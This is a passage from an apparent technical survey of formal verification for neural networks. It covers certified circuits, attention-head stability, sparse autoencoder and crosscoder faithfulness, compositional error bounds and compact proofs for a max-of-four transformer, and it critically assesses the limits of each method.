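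A related benchmark concerns drone stability. A trained function V assigns a number to each state, and the verifier tries to prove that the controller always reduces V within a given region, which drives the drone toward its target state. α,β-CROWN proved 68 of the 80 properties and disproved the other 12. Sasaki (2026) describes a companion competition for controllers that operate in a loop with a physical system.

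These proofs depend on the model of the physical system. In the drone benchmark, that model is a small ReLU network trained to approximate the equations of motion, which makes verification easier. The stability guarantee applies to a real drone only if its motion stays close enough to the network's predictions.

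## Certificates for circuits, attention heads and learned features

Verifiers can also check claims about how a network works. Researchers who report that a few components produce some behavior, or that a feature stands for a concept, usually rely on a limited number of examples, so another input could contradict the claim. A certificate proves such a claim for every input in a stated set. As with output properties, its value depends on whether that set contains inputs the network will receive.

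### Circuits in small vision models

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, such as neurons or attention heads, that researchers think can produce some behavior without the rest. To test a circuit, they use a form of patching that replaces the activations of all other components with fixed values, often zeros or averages, and then compare the output with the full network's.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* turns the comparison into a verification problem by joining the network to a copy of the circuit, giving both the same image, and adding an output for the difference between their scores. The verifier α,β-CROWN then tries to prove that this difference stays within a tolerance δ for every image in small boxes around three chosen images. Another certificate holds the image fixed and varies the patched values over all those that the removed components take when the full network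 processes any image in a box.

To find a circuit, the researchers start with the whole network and try deleting each component in turn. They keep a deletion only if the verifier proves that the remaining circuit still agrees with the network. The standard method runs the same search but checks agreement only on the three images. The table compares the two methods over about 100 sets of images per benchmark. The last column gives the share of the standard method's circuits that agreed with the network throughout the boxes.

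| Benchmark | Components in the network | Average size, standard | Average size, certified | Standard circuits that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-10 images | 72 filters | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% |

Certified circuits always pass, because the search rejects any deletion that would make them fail. The comparison is still useful because it shows that, on every benchmark, more than half of the standard circuits failed, although they were only slightly smaller than the certified ones. Certification took between 3 and 50 minutes per circuit on average, while the standard search took less than a second.

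Standard circuits, which are found by patching in zeros or averages, also did poorly when the researchers varied the patched values. Between 33 and 63 percent passed, depending on the benchmark. The certified circuits for CIFAR-10 kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, or 91 percent. Circuits that large explain very little, because a whole network trivially agrees with itself.

Each circuit's boxes contain only three real images and slightly altered versions of them. For classifiers, the certificate limits only the correct class's score. If the network scores an image of a cat 5 for "cat" and 4 for "dog", a circuit that scores it 5 for "cat" and 6 for "dog" can pass, although it picks the wrong class.

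### Proving that a circuit is minimal

A circuit that agrees with the network may still contain parts it doesn't need. The paper illustrates this with a network much like the two-neuron example from the first section:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x.

For x between 0 and 1, the output is x. Deleting either the first ReLU or the final x changes the output to 0, and deleting the second ReLU changes it to 2x. A search that deletes one component at a time therefore keeps all three, even though deleting both ReLUs together leaves the output unchanged.

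The paper calls a circuit locally minimal if no single component can be removed, and subset-minimal if no group of components can be removed. Even a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest, because a different circuit with fewer components might do the same job.

The one-at-a-time search reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a circuit that agrees with the network never breaks the agreement. The example violates this condition because the circuit containing only x agrees with the network, but adding one of the ReLUs breaks the agreement. The researchers prove that the condition holds for circuits with both certificates if the patched values come from a set of images that includes the input boxes. They also assume that activations from any two parts of the network can occur together in any combination.

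That last assumption fails for an ordinary layered network. The first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so one image's first-layer activations can't occur with another image's second-layer activations if the two images' second-layer activations differ. As stated, the assumption holds only if every layer after the first is constant over the whole set. The theorem about subset-minimal circuits is therefore vacuous for trained networks, though the certificates of agreement don't depend on it.

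The same problem affects the paper's lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit. The method looks for groups of components whose deletion breaks agreement, and the bound relies on the inference that every valid circuit must contain at least one member of each group. In the example, each of the three components forms such a group by itself, so the bound would be 3, but the smallest circuit has one component. No circuit in the experiments was smaller than the bound, which suggests that the inference may often hold in practice even though the proof doesn't apply.

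### Where an attention head looks

Researchers often name an attention head after the position it weights most. Zhang and colleagues, whose output certificates for GPT-2 appear in the previous section, also certified that a head's largest weight stays on the same position when every embedding entry changes by up to ε.

The softmax preserves the order of the attention scores, so it's enough to prove that the top score stays highest. In the first layer, each score is a product of two linear functions of the embeddings, apart from the effect of normalization. The top score's lead over any other score is therefore a quadratic polynomial in the changes, and the method bounds it by assuming that each term takes its lowest possible value. Suppose the lead is 0.5 + 0.2a − 0.1ab, where a and b range from −1 to 1. It can't fall below 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the top score stays ahead.

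Other certificates bound the total weight on chosen positions, or how widely a head spreads its attention, using the fact that attention weights add up to 1. Suppose separate bounds put three weights in the ranges [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. The lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is 0.2 larger than the second. Without the sum constraint, the ranges would allow the first two weights to tie at 0.5.

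Zhang and colleagues applied the method to heads 0.1 and 0.10 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues had previously labeled both duplicate-token heads, which attend from a repeated word to its earlier appearance. The table gives results for 60 prompts that repeat a name.

| Head | Fits the label with no change | Certified at ε = 0.0005 | Certified at ε = 0.001 | Certified at ε = 0.002 |
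|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 60 of 60 prompts | 100% | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 36 of 60 prompts | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

According to the paper, looking at single inputs can't reveal this gap, but the heads already differed before any change to the embeddings. A missing certificate also doesn't prove that a head is unstable, because the bound could be loose, though it is probably not very loose here. In a test of all 12 heads in this layer at ε = 0.001, the method certified 70.2 percent of cases, and attacks failed to move the top position in 72.7 percent.

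Stable attention also doesn't show that a head has a particular role. A head that always attended to the first token would pass every test of this kind on any prompt. In a toy model with 1,218 parameters, the head with steadier attention was the less useful one. Over 20 training runs, removing the steadier head left the model with an average accuracy of 84.5 percent under attack, compared with 78.5 percent when the head to remove was chosen using gradients.

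The sets in these tests are very small. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 3 to 7 percent, given in the previous section, is for radii of 0.001 to 0.002 as a share of the distance between the two closest tokens, whose embeddings differ by at most 0.030 in any entry. The same radii are 1 to 2 percent of the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbor, which is 0.106. The two heads separated most clearly at a radius of 0.0005, which is less than 2 percent of the distance between the two closest tokens.

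These distances come from BERT-tiny, a much smaller model, so they are only a rough guide to GPT-2. If GPT-2's tokens are similarly spaced, each set contains one real prompt and no other text.

The results for deeper layers are weaker. At ε = 0.001, the method certified 47.9 percent of cases in GPT-2's second layer, while 78.1 percent survived attack. In the third layer, where the test used a single prompt, the figures were 27.1 and 62.5 percent. These certificates, like those for outputs, rest on sampled estimates and aren't strict proofs.

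Some figures also conflict with the claim that the method is sound. If every certificate is valid, the share of cases certified can't exceed the share that survives attack. In GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.001, the method certified that the chosen positions kept enough attention in 95.4 percent of cases, but only 89.0 percent survived attack. At ε = 0.005, the figures were 85.4 and 44.8 percent. Unless the two tests measured different things, many of these certificates are false. The same test's certificates for the top position showed no such conflict.

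In a further experiment on BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues built regions that each enclose five paraphrases of a sentence. Both of the first layer's heads passed nearly every test in the small boxes, but they differed in the larger regions. Depending on the sentence, one head kept its top position in 43 to 57 percent of cases and the other in 0 to 57 percent. We learn more about a head from lower success rates over these regions than from perfect ones over boxes that contain a single sentence.

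### Learned features under synonym substitution

Much interpretability research describes a model through a replacement network. Researchers use sparse autoencoders, whose dictionary items are also called features, and transcoders, which imitate the output of a feed-forward block. We learn about the model from a description of the features only if the replacement network matches the model.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) first measured how much paraphrasing changes the 20 most active features. They tested sparse autoencoders for five language models and transcoders for four of those models. They calculated the overlap between two lists of features by dividing the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one list. Two lists of 20 that share 10 features therefore have an overlap of 10/30, or about 0.33.

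Swapping one word for a synonym reduced the overlap in the worst layer to between 0.27 and 0.70. An overlap of 0.27 means the lists share about 8 or 9 of their 20 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to between 0.05 and 0.38, or roughly 2 to 11 shared features.

High overlap alone would be a vacuous guarantee, because a replacement network with the same features active on every input would have perfect overlap and provide no information about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also certify how closely the replacement matches the model. For a transcoder, they subtract its output from the feed-forward block's and use a verifier to bound every entry of the difference by a number δ. For a sparse autoencoder, they do the same with the activations and their reconstruction.

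On GPT-2, the certified gap for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1 was below 1. Ladner and Althoff saw changes of similar size in the model's own residual stream when they paraphrased the input, so the reconstruction error could be as large as the effect a researcher wants to study. The gap grew in later layers. Attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds can't fully explain the growth.

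Ladner and Althoff fine-tuned the layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a loss computed over whole sets of activations, much like the certified training described in the previous section. This cut the certified gap by about 90 percent and the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9.

Even so, the verifier could prove for only 2 or 3 of the top 20 features that they stay on the list when the input changes. Ladner and Althoff attribute this mainly to GPT-2, whose most likely next token changes for 21 percent of the one-word substitutions. If a model's computation changes, the features of a faithful replacement network should change too. This explanation is plausible, but the next token stayed the same for the other 79 percent, and part of the low count may come from a loose bound.

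The certificate also does not cover the model's output. GPT-2 Small's residual stream has 768 entries, so an error of up to δ in each can move the vector by up to √768 × δ, or about 28δ. The effect on the logits depends on all the later layers.

Ideally, the set would contain every combination of synonyms. With five choices for each of ten words, that is nearly 10 million sentences, so Ladner and Althoff describe them together as a region around the synonyms' embeddings. Current verifiers can't propagate this region through a full language model, so in the experiments they instead built a separate region at each layer around the activations of particular paraphrases. Unlike most of the noise in a small box, these activations come from real sentences. But the activations of another paraphrase could fall outside the regions, so the certificates don't cover all synonym substitutions.

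### A circuit that matches a program

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) checks whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program on every input in a declared domain. In one task, the program finds an opening quotation mark and chooses the matching closing mark. The proof compares only the candidate answers, here the single and double quotation marks, not the rest of the vocabulary.

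The most direct method is to give a solver the circuit's equations and have it search for an input on which the circuit and the program disagree. If no such input exists, the two are equivalent on the domain. Somani did this for two tasks, each with 128 inputs, in a model with about 8,000 parameters. In larger models, attention multiplies so many activations together that the solver can't handle the equations.

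Another method trains a small ReLU network, called a surrogate, to imitate the circuit, and then compares the program with the surrogate. The comparison proves something about the circuit only on inputs where the surrogate matches the circuit. If the surrogate matches the circuit on 990 of 1,000 inputs and the program matches the surrogate on all 1,000, the program differs from the circuit on the other 10.

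The surrogate method exposed a false explanation. A program for closing quotation marks agreed with all the examples used to select it, but the solver found a counterexample. For the sequence `!"!`, the program output a double quotation mark, while the circuit and its surrogate both output a single one. The program's answer is the sensible one, but the goal was to describe the circuit, including its mistakes.

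Somani then searched for circuits in a model the size of GPT-2 Small, with some components changed to make verification easier. The circuits were for two tasks, choosing a closing quotation mark and choosing between square and curly closing brackets. In each of three rounds, Somani selected circuits using one set of prompts and tested them on new ones.

| Prompts used for selection | New prompts | Quotation circuit correct | Bracket circuit correct |
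|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 256 | 247 |
| 512 | 256 | 256 | 255 |
| 768 | 512 | 511 | 512 |

The bracket circuit in the last round was correct on every new prompt, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads. Like the CIFAR-10 circuits that kept nearly every filter, it agreed with the model but included too much of it to be a useful explanation.

Somani therefore built a circuit that a solver could verify, first removing the model's normalization layers and then replacing the attention patterns of two heads with programs that choose positions by rule. Retraining the whole model around these programs restored its accuracy, but the model could then make the same decisions without them. In the final version, Somani trained only the weights through which the two heads read and write information.

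The resulting circuit has three connections, which run from the embeddings to the first feed-forward block, from there to one of the program heads, and from that head to the logits. In 67 seconds, Somani's verifier proved that the circuit chooses the right quotation mark for all 1,280 prompts in the domain, and that deleting any one connection gives the wrong answer for 640 of them. Perplexity on web text (lower is better) rose from 24.67 to 25.57.

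The proof also covers any change of up to 0.01 in each entry of the circuit's last vector. With no normalization, the margin is a linear function of that vector, so the exact radius is

margin / (sum of the absolute differences between the two tokens' unembedding rows).

For example, a margin of 3 and a sum of 200 give a radius of 0.015. The smallest radius over the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515. This bound is tight, but it concerns changes to an internal vector that real prompts may never produce.

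### The case for exact claims on bounded domains

Somani sees such limited proofs as a realistic goal for interpretability. We can't expect to prove that a large language model never produces harmful text, because the possible inputs are too varied and "harmful" has no formal definition. Similarly, programmers can't prove that a web browser will never crash, but they can prove that a particular routine never misuses memory. A proof about one mechanism can likewise hold without exception on a bounded domain, and a failed proof can supply a counterexample.

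The experiments give good reasons to check every input in a domain instead of a sample. Most of the standard vision circuits matched the network on the chosen images but failed on slightly altered ones. The first quotation program matched all its examples but was still wrong.

Somani's declared list also has an advantage over the small boxes used for GPT-2's attention heads, because every item on it is a real prompt. But because the list is finite, anyone can check the circuit's decisions by running it on each item, as Somani acknowledges. The formal proof adds exact arithmetic and the guarantee about continuous changes to the last vector. The proof doesn't show that the circuit generalizes, because Somani used all 1,280 prompts to build it and kept none for testing. The solver found a short input outside the list on which the circuit fails.

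A larger difficulty is that a proof about a circuit may not limit what the whole model does. When Somani removed both program heads from the full model, the model still chose the right quotation mark for 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It already had this backup route before Somani installed the programs. Finding the route took a separate experiment on the full model, because the solver worked on the circuit with everything else deleted.

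With the two heads disabled, this model would therefore still match quotation marks on 98 percent of the prompts, even though the proof of how the circuit works is correct. To rule out the behavior, a proof would also have to cover the rest of the network.

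## Combining certificates across layers

Researchers can also build a proof about a whole network out of proofs about its parts. This helps because a verifier that can handle one block of a language model often runs out of memory or loses too much precision on the full model. One common method gives each block a contract, which states that inputs in one set always produce outputs in another. Another common method tracks approximation error from block to block.

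### Contracts between blocks

Suppose one block sends every input in box A to an output in box B, and the next block sends every input in box C to an output in box D. If B fits inside C, the two blocks together send A into D. The same argument extends to any number of blocks. The chain proves a property of the whole network if the first box contains every input of interest and every output in the last box is acceptable.

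*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool built on this rule mainly to save memory. On a 24-gigabyte graphics card, two leading verifiers ran out of memory on CIFAR-10 classifiers with more than 9 residual blocks. CoVeNN cuts the network into pieces and runs an ordinary verifier on each.

Choosing the boxes is the hard part. In the paper's example, the first piece of a network outputs two numbers. A crude calculation puts them in [−5, 5] and [−10, 10], but these ranges are too wide for the verifier to prove anything useful about the second piece. On sampled inputs, the numbers stay within [−2, 2] and [−4, 4], but other inputs could fall outside those ranges. CoVeNN therefore guesses ranges in between, [−3, 3] and [−5, 5].

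The verifier can't prove this guess, but its attempt shows how far to widen the box. For example, if it proves that the first number plus 3 is always at least −1, the number is at least −4. The corrected ranges, [−4, 4] and [−7, 7], are valid and still narrow enough for the proof about the second piece to succeed.

On 140 properties of 7 networks, CoVeNN proved nearly seven times as many properties as existing verifiers. When it fails to prove a property, it returns "unknown" instead of a counterexample, because the intermediate boxes can contain activations that no input produces.

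Better guesses can't always fix this. Suppose we cut the network for the two-neuron margin from the output-bounds example, m(x) = 0.25 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), after the hidden layer. For x in [−1, 1], each hidden value covers [0, 1], so the smallest valid box is a square. At the corner (0, 1), the margin would be −0.75, so no contract made of boxes can prove that the margin is positive, but the contract "the two hidden values are equal" proves it immediately.

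### How errors grow from block to block

The other method compares the network with a copy in which an approximation replaces each block. Let e_l be the distance between the two sets of activations after block l. If the block has Lipschitz constant K_l, it can stretch the existing error by at most that factor. If its approximation adds a new error of at most δ_l, then

e_l ≤ K_l e_(l−1) + δ_l.

Starting from no error and applying this rule L times gives

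e_L ≤ δ_L + K_L δ_(L−1) + K_L K_(L−1) δ_(L−2) + …,

so every block's error gets multiplied by the constants of all the blocks after it. If K and δ are the same for every block, the sum is δ(K^L − 1)/(K − 1), or Lδ when K = 1. The table uses δ = 0.01.

| K | Error bound after 12 layers | Error bound after 48 layers | Most that an input change of 1 can grow to in 12 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.95 | 2.8 trillion | 4,096 |
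| 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.28 |

An error of 40.95 can be small relative to the differences between outputs. If every layer doubled every difference, two inputs at a distance of 1 would end up 4,096 apart, and the error would be only 1 percent of that distance. But K is the stretch factor in the direction that a layer stretches most. In a trained network, the differences that decide the answer usually grow much more slowly, while the proof must allow for errors that grow at the maximum rate.

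Zhang and colleagues got the error bound of 125 mentioned earlier by multiplying Lipschitz bounds across the blocks of a four-layer toy transformer. The blocks have Lipschitz bounds of 20.3, 9.4, 11.6 and 25.7. The error bound was 1.15 after the first block, and each new block multiplied it by that block's Lipschitz bound, giving 10.7 after two blocks and 125 after three. The estimates from sampled inputs grew only from 0.005 to 0.06.

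*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves the general formula in the proof assistant Lean and applies it to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. The formula is correct, but Andric assumes the Lipschitz condition and measures each block's error on a set of prompts, so the formula's premises are not proved for the real model. The "approximations" were copies of the original blocks with the same weights, so the errors came only from differences in how two programs did the arithmetic. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the bound would be useful for a simpler explanation of the model.

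Multiplying measured growth factors instead of provable constants gives much smaller numbers. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026), the product stayed below 530 for models with up to 7 billion parameters, whereas the most accurate of the constrained transformers described earlier had a provable bound of 10^264. The paper describes the measured product as an empirical diagnostic, not a worst-case guarantee.

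Errors build up in practice, though far less than the worst case allows. *WitCert* (2026) studies coarse rounding of the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. Rounding them in any one of 28 layers did not reduce accuracy, but rounding them in all 28 lowered it from 100 to 95.8 percent. *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) describes a system that bounds the rounding error of every attention step. The errors were small at each step but accumulated across layers and generated tokens, which changed close decisions. On some tasks with 8,000 tokens of context, the system scored 6.9 percentage points below the original model.

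### A proof built from a crosscoder

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the same recurrence to turn a learned dictionary into a proof of a model's performance. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder, but it reconstructs the activations at many layers from one list of feature strengths. Researchers wrote earlier compact proofs by hand for each model and task, whereas this method would work for any model with a crosscoder.

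Let a_l be the model's activations at layer l, u the list of feature strengths, and D_l u the crosscoder's reconstruction. If f_l is the function that the layer computes, the triangle inequality gives

|a_l − D_l u| ≤ |f_l(a_(l−1)) − f_l(D_(l−1) u)| + |f_l(D_(l−1) u) − D_l u|.

The first term on the right is at most K_l times the previous layer's error. The second is the new error, which measures how badly the crosscoder predicts the layer's output when the layer's input is the crosscoder's own reconstruction. After the last layer, the distance between the model's output and the correct output is at most the accumulated error plus the last reconstruction's distance from the correct output.

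Computing the new error exactly would require running the layer on every input, which a compact proof is meant to avoid. The paper therefore gives each feature a function that predicts the feature's effect from its strength alone. Anyone checking the proof could tabulate these functions in advance and add up their outputs. The sum leaves out the interaction error, the part of the layer's output that depends on several features at once.

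In a feed-forward layer, the proof approximates each neuron by its dominant feature, the one that contributes most to the neuron's input. Suppose three features contribute 3, −1 and 0.5. The neuron's true output is ReLU(2.5) = 2.5, and the dominant feature alone gives 3, so the error is 0.5. The proof bounds this error by 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because it adds the sizes of the smaller contributions and ignores their signs. If the neuron's outgoing weights have length 2, the error becomes 1 and the bound becomes 3.

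The paper states that the resulting bounds are non-vacuous within a single feed-forward layer but vacuous for the full model. The proof also doesn't fully treat attention or layer normalization, so it can't yet cover a whole transformer, even with a looser bound. In addition, the experiments choose a different dominant feature for each input, while the proof needs functions that don't depend on the other features. The paper suggests that an extended proof could allow the choice to vary by input.

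### A training penalty from the failed bound

The interaction error was still useful as a training signal. In ordinary crosscoders trained on a 33-million-parameter model that writes short stories, the dominant feature supplied on average 30 percent of the total size of the contributions to a neuron. Training with a penalty on every contribution except the largest raised this share to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92 percent with a 25 percent increase.

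They then deleted every feature except the dominant one at each neuron in the second layer. The dominant feature can differ between neurons and tokens, so the layer as a whole may still use several features. An ordinary crosscoder kept 10 percent of the performance it had with all its features, while one with a moderate penalty kept 63 percent. A penalty five times as strong halved the performance of the full reconstruction.

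The change didn't make the features harder to interpret. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature and then used it to judge which tokens activate that feature. It recognized 88 percent of the activating tokens for the penalized crosscoder and 90 percent for the ordinary one.

Depth remains a problem, however. Even with all features in place, the reconstruction preserved over 90 percent of the model's performance in the first layer but only 13 percent in the last. Having fewer interactions tightens each step of the proof, but it can't make up for a reconstruction that misses most of what the last layer does.

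### Joining certificates for replacement networks

Ladner and Althoff propose using contracts to extend their certificates for sparse autoencoders and transcoders to a whole language model. Those certificates use a separate box of paraphrase activations at each layer. The contracts would instead form a chain, starting from a box that contains the embeddings of every allowed synonym. A verifier would then have to show that each block's outputs fit inside the next block's box, and that the replacement network stays close to the model throughout every box.

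If a block's outputs don't fit in the next box, the developer can enlarge that box, though this may cause the following block to fail. The developer can also give the verifier more time to find a tighter bound, or retrain the block so that its outputs vary less. Any improvement early in the network makes the later boxes easier to satisfy.

Ladner and Althoff report that the boxes they can currently certify are too small for this, by a factor of about 5 at layer 6 of GPT-2. Closing that gap may be harder than the factor of 5 suggests. In a separate test at the same layer, they used boxes with equal width in every direction and a sparse autoencoder retrained for verification. The median certified error rose from 95 when each entry could change by 0.1 to about 18,000 when it could change by 0.5, so a fivefold increase in width made the bound nearly 200 times looser.

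The paraphrase boxes gave a median bound of about 50, even though their widest entry could typically change by 0.69. This is probably because most other entries changed much less. Boxes based on real text are therefore easier to certify than uniform ones, but a box wide enough to contain everything the previous block might output would lose some of that advantage.

Even a complete chain of contracts would bound each replacement network's error only on the original model's activations. If the replacements ran in sequence, each one would receive slightly wrong inputs from the one before, so a guarantee about the combined system would also need the error recurrence.

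### Facts that hold at every depth

Some facts about a transformer hold exactly at any depth. Attention weights add up to 1, so each entry of a head's output is a weighted average of the corresponding entries at the positions it reads. Suppose a head reads two positions that both hold the value 10, and each weight could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. Treating the weights as independent gives an output between 8 and 12, but because they add up to 1, the output must be exactly 10.

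Layer normalization fixes the size of its output. Before the learned scaling, the d entries add up to 0 and their squares add up to d, apart from a small constant in the divisor that can only make them smaller. If one entry is z, the other d − 1 entries add up to −z and their squares add up to d − z². The square of a sum of d − 1 numbers is at most d − 1 times the sum of their squares, so

z² ≤ (d − 1)(d − z²), which gives |z| ≤ √(d − 1).

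In a vector of 768 entries, as in GPT-2 Small, each entry lies between −27.7 and 27.7. This bound is the same at every depth and for every perturbation of the input.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much each fact helps in a two-layer toy transformer. The table gives the width of the output bounds when every embedding entry can change by up to ε.

| Facts built into the proof | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
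|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.10 | 4,481 |
| Attention weights add up to 1 | 0.70 | 656 |
| Layer normalization fixes the size | 1.10 | 8.3 |
| Both | 0.70 | 7.6 |

The sum of the attention weights tightens the bound for small perturbations, and normalization keeps it from becoming extremely large for big ones. The bound can still be nearly vacuous, however. In a larger model with 128 entries per token, its width was 233 at ε = 0.01 and 234 at ε = 0.1. Increasing the perturbation tenfold barely changed the width, which suggests that the bound depended mostly on the fixed size of the normalized vectors and little on the trained weights.

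These facts also didn't make layer-by-layer proofs work well. In the four-layer toy model at ε = 0.005, carrying the sets through one layer at a time certified the top attention position in 12.5 percent of cases in the third layer and none in the fourth, although attacks failed to change it in 95 percent of cases in the third layer and 80 percent in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues avoid this drop by approximating all the preceding layers in one step, but that method relies on the sampled error estimates. It certified 85 percent of cases in the fourth layer, more than the 80 percent in which attacks failed, so some of those certificates are probably false.

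### When composition works

The clearest successes are the proofs for small controllers described earlier, which show that no step takes the system out of a marked set of states. Each step's output set therefore fits inside the next step's input set. This invariant is much more informative than the size of a normalized vector because it depends on the trained weights and guarantees that the system stays within its safety limits.

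Contraction also limits how much error can accumulate. If every block has K = 0.9 and adds an error of at most 0.01, the total never exceeds 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however deep the network is. But contraction also shrinks the differences between inputs that should get different answers. After 48 such blocks, two inputs that started at a distance of 1 are at most 0.006 apart, well below the error bound of 0.1. Layers that preserve distances, such as the orthogonal layers in certified image classifiers, avoid this problem, and errors grow only in proportion to depth.

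Ordinary transformers have neither property. The 1 + K rule for residual blocks cannot prove that a block contracts. For instance, a block that computes x − 0.5x halves every difference, but the rule gives it a constant of 1.5. Bounding the block as a whole would show the contraction, but tight bounds for attention still cover only small pieces. For example, *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, from November 2026, bounds the output of a single head along one chosen direction.

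Retraining the blocks could make them satisfy their contracts, much as certified training makes image classifiers easier to verify. So far, Ladner and Althoff have retrained only the replacement networks. This reduces the certified error within each box and makes larger boxes more practical, but whether one block's outputs fit inside the next box depends on GPT-2's own weights.

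## Compact proofs built from an understanding of the model

A compact proof uses an explanation of how a particular trained model works to bound the model's performance with far less computation than running the model on every input. Most of the proofs described so far instead apply one general method to any network of a given type. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) introduced the approach on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Its proofs cover every possible input, but the shortest ones give loose bounds.

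### A program that returns a bound

The theorem has the form

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every set of weights M,

where C is a program that reads a model's weights and returns a number. The proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that the inequality holds whatever the weights are, and the second is the record of running C on the trained model. If C returns 0.95, the model is right on at least 95 percent of inputs. The first part is short, so Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the second.

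C could always return 0, which needs no computation but gives a vacuous bound. It could also run the model on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but the longest proof. Researchers look for a program between these extremes that runs quickly and returns a bound close to the true accuracy.

The inequality holds for any weights, but the number C returns depends on them. For an untrained network, that number can't exceed the network's accuracy, so a high number is evidence that the model learned something.

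The explanation of the model determines what C checks in detail and what it only bounds. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, replacing the parts it leaves out with zeros or averages, as in the circuit tests described earlier. A proof can't assume that those parts behave like averages, so it uses the values that would reduce the model's performance most. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal, or worst-case, ablation.

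For example, suppose the explained part of a model gives the right answer a lead of 5 over every other answer. If the unexplained part can reduce this lead by at most 3, the model is right. If the proof can only show that the reduction is at most 6, it has to count the input as an error, even if the true reduction is 0.1.

### How the model finds the largest number

Each model takes four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible inputs. It has one attention head and about 8,300 weights, with no feed-forward block or normalization. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5 percent of the possible inputs. On average, the models were correct on 99.92 percent of all inputs.

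The model outputs its answer at the last position. The head's attention scores there barely depend on the last number, but they rise by about 1.24 for each increase of one in the number the head attends to. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of a number that is smaller by one. For the input 12, 5, 10, 11, the weights are about 73 percent on 12, 21 percent on 11, 6 percent on 10 and almost nothing on 5.

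The head then copies the numbers it attends to, raising each number's logit in proportion to its attention weight. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about one input in 7,000. The last number also affects the logits directly through the residual stream, and the order of the numbers slightly influences attention and copying, but both effects are minor.

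### Replacing 17 million cases with 87,000

Running the model on every input takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. The next proof is much shorter because it checks only inputs with at most three different numbers.

To see why, ignore the order of the numbers for now. Let m be the largest number, q the last one, and x and y the other two. Consider some wrong answer. Copying a number t gives the wrong answer a lead of v(t) over m, which is usually negative, and the direct effect of q adds a lead of d. The head averages the leads from copying with weights proportional to exp(a(t)), where a(t) is the attention score of t. Multiplying the total lead by the sum of these weights, which is positive, shows that the wrong answer beats m exactly when

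g(m) + g(q) + g(x) + g(y) > 0, where g(t) = exp(a(t)) × (v(t) + d).

If this sum is positive, it stays positive when we replace whichever of x and y has the smaller g with a copy of the other. A failure on m, x, y, q therefore implies a failure on m, x, x, q or on m, y, y, q, so checking these two simpler inputs is enough to show that the model gets the original right.

Gross and colleagues call this a convexity property. It leaves about 87,000 combinations of a largest, a last and a third number to check, not counting variations in how often each appears. The full proof also accounts for the order of the numbers by assuming the worst order.

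The cubic proof is named for its number of operations, which grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 2²⁵ operations, or 34 million, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3 percent. The guarantee is about 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as an error if any of its simplified versions could fail in the worst order.

### Two tricks for shorter proofs

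A sub-cubic proof is too short to examine every combination of three numbers, so it relies more heavily on the explanation. The head gives little weight to numbers well below the largest, so it hardly matters which of them appear. The proof therefore groups all the numbers that are below the largest by at least a certain gap, usually 1 to 5. It assumes the worst copying behavior and the most distracting attention score of any number in the group, even if these belong to different numbers.

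Finding the right gaps by a simple search can take longer than brute force, but checking a given table of gaps is fast. The length of the proof therefore reflects the computation needed to check it, not to discover it.

Treating related quantities separately can make the bound very loose, as with interval bounds. Suppose the right answer's lead is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and the compute budget for a proof allows checking only two of the variables at once.

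| y | Possible values of f | Possible values of g | Smallest f + g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 or 11 | −9 or −8 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |

The lead is always at least 1, but minimizing f and g separately gives a bound of 0 − 9 = −9, because f is smallest at y = 2 and g at y = 1. The "mean plus difference" trick first averages f over x, which gives 10.5 for y = 1 and 0.5 for y = 2, and adds this average to g, whose minimum is then 1.5 in both rows. The rest of f is −0.5 or 0.5, so the bound is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, which is exact. The trick works well here because f depends mostly on y, and knowing how the model works helps researchers find quantities like this.

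A second trick uses the fact that adding the same amount to every logit, or to every attention score, doesn't change the model's predictions, so only the differences within each row of a matrix matter. Suppose we multiply the row (2, 1) by a matrix with the rows (100, 101) and (50, 49). The result is (250, 251), whose entries differ by 1. The entries in each row of the matrix also differ by 1, so the trick bounds the difference in the result by 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. A bound based on the matrix's spectral norm would be about 500.

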